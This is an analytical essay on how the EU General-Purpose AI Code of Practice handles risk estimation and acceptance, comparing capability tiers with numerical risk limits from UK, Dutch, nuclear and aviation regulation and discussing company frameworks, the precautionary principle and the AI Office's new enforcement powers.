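The estimate can use numbers, words or both. The examples in Measure 3.4 include a single word such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, and ranges of percentages and euros. Matrices can misrank risks, but they keep likelihood and magnitude separate, whereas a single word such as "moderate" combines them. An official who reads that the risk of an attack on the power grid is "moderate" can't tell whether the company expects frequent small blackouts or a very rare ruinous one.

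To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", levels that determine which safeguards a model needs. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory may add estimates of risk or measures of how the model tends to behave. It can use other criteria instead only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four that the Code specifies.

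The Code therefore requires companies to estimate both likelihood and severity, but lets them define the tiers that determine whether a risk is acceptable by capability alone. Suppose two companies each have a model in the tier for models that can find and exploit flaws in grid software unaided, and both have installed the filters and monitoring their frameworks prescribe for that tier. One estimates the remaining chance of a deadly blackout at 1 in 100,000 a year, the other at 1 in 500. Because the tier depends only on what the models can do, it gives neither company a reason to stop.

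Other parts of the Code narrow this gap. The signatory must take its estimate into account and explain how its tiers ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, since many low risks can add up to a large one. In a report to the AI Office, it must justify going ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The company with the 1 in 500 estimate would find this report much harder to write. But no measure in the Code specifies what likelihood is too high.

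The safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and users who get around safeguards. If a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, and its earlier tests have understated scores by up to 10 points, the company should apply those safeguards at a measured score of 40 per cent.

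A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. Depending on the case, it can keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, and it can add safeguards. It must then repeat the assessment. Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a company can't avoid the decision by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

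A signatory can still change its criteria, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days of confirming it. The framework has to be final at least two weeks before the model's release, but by then the signatory may already know how the model performed. The AI Office could at least see from the record of changes that a signatory had relaxed a tier shortly after its model reached that tier.

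### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Setting tiers by capability is practical for companies because they can test capability. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of harm of a given magnitude. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these address harm directly, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

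For example, suppose a company wants to keep the yearly chance that an attack on a chemical plant kills 50 or more people below 1 in 5,000. Its analysts expect ten attempts a year and think one successful attack in five would kill that many. Each attempt's chance of success then has to stay below 1 in 10,000. If experts judge that a model that solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking exercises would raise that chance above the limit, the company can use 40 per cent as its capability threshold.

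Testers can apply this threshold without knowing about attackers, but whoever set it had to make assumptions about them. If the number of attempts rises to 20 a year, each one's chance of success has to stay below 1 in 20,000, so the threshold should come down even though the model is the same. If the plants repair their software, the threshold can go up. If a company publishes only the 40 per cent figure, outsiders cannot tell when its assumptions are out of date.

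A capability threshold also can't show whether safeguards are good enough, because adding a filter doesn't remove a model's ability to plan an attack. Crossing the threshold can trigger the use of a filter, but judging the filter requires estimating risk, including how often attackers would get past it and what they would do next.

The objection about reliability is serious, though, because the same model could be below a risk threshold by one panel's estimates and above it by another's if the panels differed as much as SaferAI's human and simulated experts did. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates became more reliable.

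They also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set such limits. This seems right, because a company that sets its own limit keeps the profits from its model while other people bear most of the harm. In the meantime, the Code does not stop a company from adding its own risk threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

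### Numerical limits in other industries

Other dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the United Kingdom's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once. If the estimated frequency of such an accident at a single major industrial activity is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, the HSE regards the risk as intolerable. It based this figure on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate around the refineries and chemical works of Canvey Island.

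An operator whose risk is below the limit still has to reduce it until any further precaution would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. This requirement resembles the Hand formula with extra weight on safety, but the Hand formula has no fixed limit.

| Field | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| UK hazardous industry (HSE) | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
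| Dutch hazardous sites | An accident that kills 10 or more people; 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year; 1 in 10 million a year |
| UK nuclear sites | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with a long-term objective of 1 in 10 million |
| US nuclear reactors | Severe damage to the reactor core | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Large aircraft in Europe and the US | A failure that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

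These figures are hard to compare directly. The American nuclear target concerns core damage, which may harm nobody outside the plant, while the British one concerns deaths. The Dutch guide value is a line on a risk curve. It allows accidents that kill ten times as many people only a hundredth of the frequency, so it gives large accidents much more weight than expected loss does. The HSE's limit is a single point on the curve, so the same limit of 1 in 5,000 applies whether a site's typical disaster would kill 50 people or 5,000.

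The aviation target looks by far the strictest partly because it covers only one hour of flight and one type of failure. Regulators started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. They then divided that rate of 1 in 10 million flight hours among an assumed 100 types of failure that could each destroy an aircraft. If a model of aircraft flew 2 million hours a year and only just met the target for each of the 100, it would have one such failure every five years on average.

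Aviation regulators don't apply this target to errors in software, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a program is to contain a design error. Instead, they require a more rigorous development process for software whose errors would have worse consequences. Severity alone sets the level of rigour, much as capability alone can set a tier under the Code, so aviation offers a respectable precedent for the Code's approach. But engineers can trace each part of an aircraft's software to a requirement and check it, which nobody can do for the billions of parameters in a language model.

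### An estimate on both sides of the limit

Suppose a company applies the HSE's limit to an AI model by estimating the yearly chance that the model will contribute to an incident that kills 50 or more people. The company's median estimate is 1 in 10,000, and it is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The limit of 1 in 5,000 is inside that range.

| Figure the company uses | Yearly chance | Compared with the limit |
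|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Half the limit |
| Mean | About 1 in 3,800 | A third above the limit |
| Upper end of the range | 1 in 1,000 | Five times the limit |

The mean is calculated on the assumption that the company's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It is higher than the median because, in absolute terms, the true figure could be much further above the median than below it. On the same assumption, there is about a 3 in 10 chance that the true figure exceeds the limit.

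A regulator who cares about expected harm should use the mean of the estimates. The Code's safety margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, which suggests using an estimate closer to the upper end. But a model about which analysts know very little would then almost always fail, even if it was harmless. The median is the worst choice here because it doesn't reflect how bad the high estimates are.

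More evidence can change whether a risk is acceptable without changing the best guess. If better tests narrowed the range to a factor of three on either side of 1 in 10,000, the mean would fall to about 1 in 8,000, which is within the limit, but the upper end would be about 1 in 3,300, which is still over it. A company should therefore decide whether to use the mean or the upper end before it sees the estimate, just as it should set the limit beforehand.

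A limit for one industrial site is also hard to apply directly to AI. A refinery threatens the people who live around it, while attackers almost everywhere can use the same AI model. If ten companies each released a model with an independent 1 in 6,000 yearly risk, every model would meet the limit, but the chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 600 a year. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

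### Levels and ratings in company frameworks

Developers' own frameworks mostly rely on capability levels. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI outlined in July how its safety and security work fits the Code. OpenAI set out its levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented new ones. High-capability models need safeguards before release, and Critical-capability models also need them during development.

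OpenAI's severity threshold is far higher than the one in the state laws. An incident that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI must still consider such an incident under California's law.

The levels do not take the likelihood of harm into account. In biology, for example, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, unlike the EU's, which changes over time. OpenAI considers likelihood only when it judges whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and the framework gives no number for "sufficiently".

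Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used a similar scale of harm. Its examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company has also published verbal ratings of the risk from misalignment, which is harm from a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

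The ratings suggest that the newer model poses a greater risk, but they don't show whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Readers may also attach very different numbers to the same words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of an incident that killed 50 people would be "very unlikely" on that scale, but 250 times the HSE's limit. A developer could keep its words and publish the range of probabilities that each one stands for, as the climate panel does.

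In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Its 65 criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the twelve had set a quantitative limit on the risk it would tolerate, or specified capabilities at which it would pause development.

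A company with a low score isn't necessarily dangerous. SaferAI develops quantitative risk models itself and took its criteria from industries that use them, so a company that refused on principle to quantify risk would lose marks even if its safeguards were excellent. The assessment also covers only what companies wrote down, and they may do more or less in practice. The 52 per cent figure is the most useful result because it shows how much companies could improve by copying one another. It also implies that nearly half of what SaferAI looked for didn't exist anywhere in the industry.

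### Acting without a usable probability

Sometimes the range is too wide to compare usefully with any limit. For such cases, recital (g) of the Code refers to the precautionary principle, the idea that people may guard against a serious risk before science has fully established it. The signatories recognise its importance particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. They also accept that, when identifying risks, they should extrapolate from how fast people are adopting models and how fast research is advancing, so a company can't dismiss a risk just because today's model is slightly too weak to cause it.

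EU courts had already set limits on precaution. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) reviewed a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU's governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. Nobody had conclusively shown that this happened, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health.

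The court upheld the ban. It held that public authorities can act before they have conclusive evidence of whether a risk is real or how large it is. But they can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture, and the scientific data available at the time must adequately support their concern. They must also decide what level of risk is unacceptable, considering how severe and reversible the harm would be, and they can't demand zero risk. Because the court described risk as a function of probability, regulators must still consider likelihood, but they can act when the evidence is too weak to quantify it.

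If the Commission kept an AI model off the market because somebody could imagine it starting a pandemic, the decision would probably fail this test. The decision would be much more likely to pass if testers had shown that the model gave accurate laboratory instructions and corrected novices' mistakes, even if nobody could estimate how many people would try to misuse it. Article 93 of the AI Act sets a comparable standard, under which the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. *Pfizer* restricts only public authorities, so a company can be as cautious with its own model as it likes.

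The main objection to precaution is that caution can also cause harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because both acting and not acting carry risks. Suppose a deadly blackout has a yearly chance of 5 in 1,000. A new AI model would add 1 in 1,000 by helping attackers and remove 2 in 1,000 by helping grid operators repair flaws. Keeping the model off the market as a precaution would leave the chance at 5 in 1,000, while releasing it would lower the chance to 4 in 1,000.

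Sunstein's objection refutes the simple rule "if in doubt, don't release", but not more modest versions of it. Sunstein himself defends special precautions against catastrophic harms. Companies can also often choose an option between full release and no release. If operators get the model some months before the public does, the chance in this example falls to 3 in 1,000 during that period. The Code lists this kind of staged access as an example of a safeguard, and recital (f) encourages methods that reduce a danger without unduly reducing useful abilities, for example in biomedicine.

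Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits, so it is unclear whether a signatory may accept a larger risk because its model does more good. In *Pfizer*, the court treated cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality, a general principle of EU law that also appears in the Code's recitals. This gives a signatory some basis for counting benefits. The public would be safer if the signatory first showed that the risk was below a fixed limit and used benefits only to decide how much further to reduce it, as operators of hazardous sites in Britain must do with costs.

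### Who checks the estimate

When a company writes its own criteria and applies them to its own estimate, somebody else needs to check both. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the European Commission gained the power to do this, through its AI Office, on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

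The Commission first used these powers later that month, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the last weekend of the month.

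In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that questions on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data went to about twenty. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests followed a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

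In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. She said the industry's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her test is simpler than the Code's. A model can be very dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them, and a company that feared her test would have a reason to describe its risks less frankly.

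A request for information is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and, in serious cases, restrict it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that would let the Commission keep a model off the market before completing its investigation, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Such an order would depend on a first impression of the evidence, so *Pfizer*'s test would matter a great deal if the company challenged the order.

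The AI Office has limited staff for this work, so it depends partly on outsiders. Agence Europe reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Commission held on how qualified and independent such evaluators need to be. Its *Call for participants* also sought experts' views on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

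Checks inside a company also matter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance. A second opinion from within the company adds very little if the manager who wants to launch a model also approves the risk estimate.

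The AI Office has also begun to interpret the rules on acceptance. Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without such safeguards. The reasoning is that one more unprotected model adds little harm, but several such models can cause large harm together even if each adds little. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

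Even honest estimates may be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Their evaluations also focus on the public version of a model and cover trusted-access programmes less consistently, though these programmes can change the risk considerably. If a company offers a version with fewer safeguards to 1,000 vetted laboratories, the likelihood of misuse depends on how well it vets them, which a test of the public version doesn't measure.

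The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its staff could use them to check a claim that a model can't carry out an attack on a power grid, but not to check how many people will attempt one or how long the power would stay off. To estimate the number of attempts, the AI Office can draw on companies' records of how people use their models, which it wants companies to use in their risk assessments. It would have to ask grid operators how long an outage would last.
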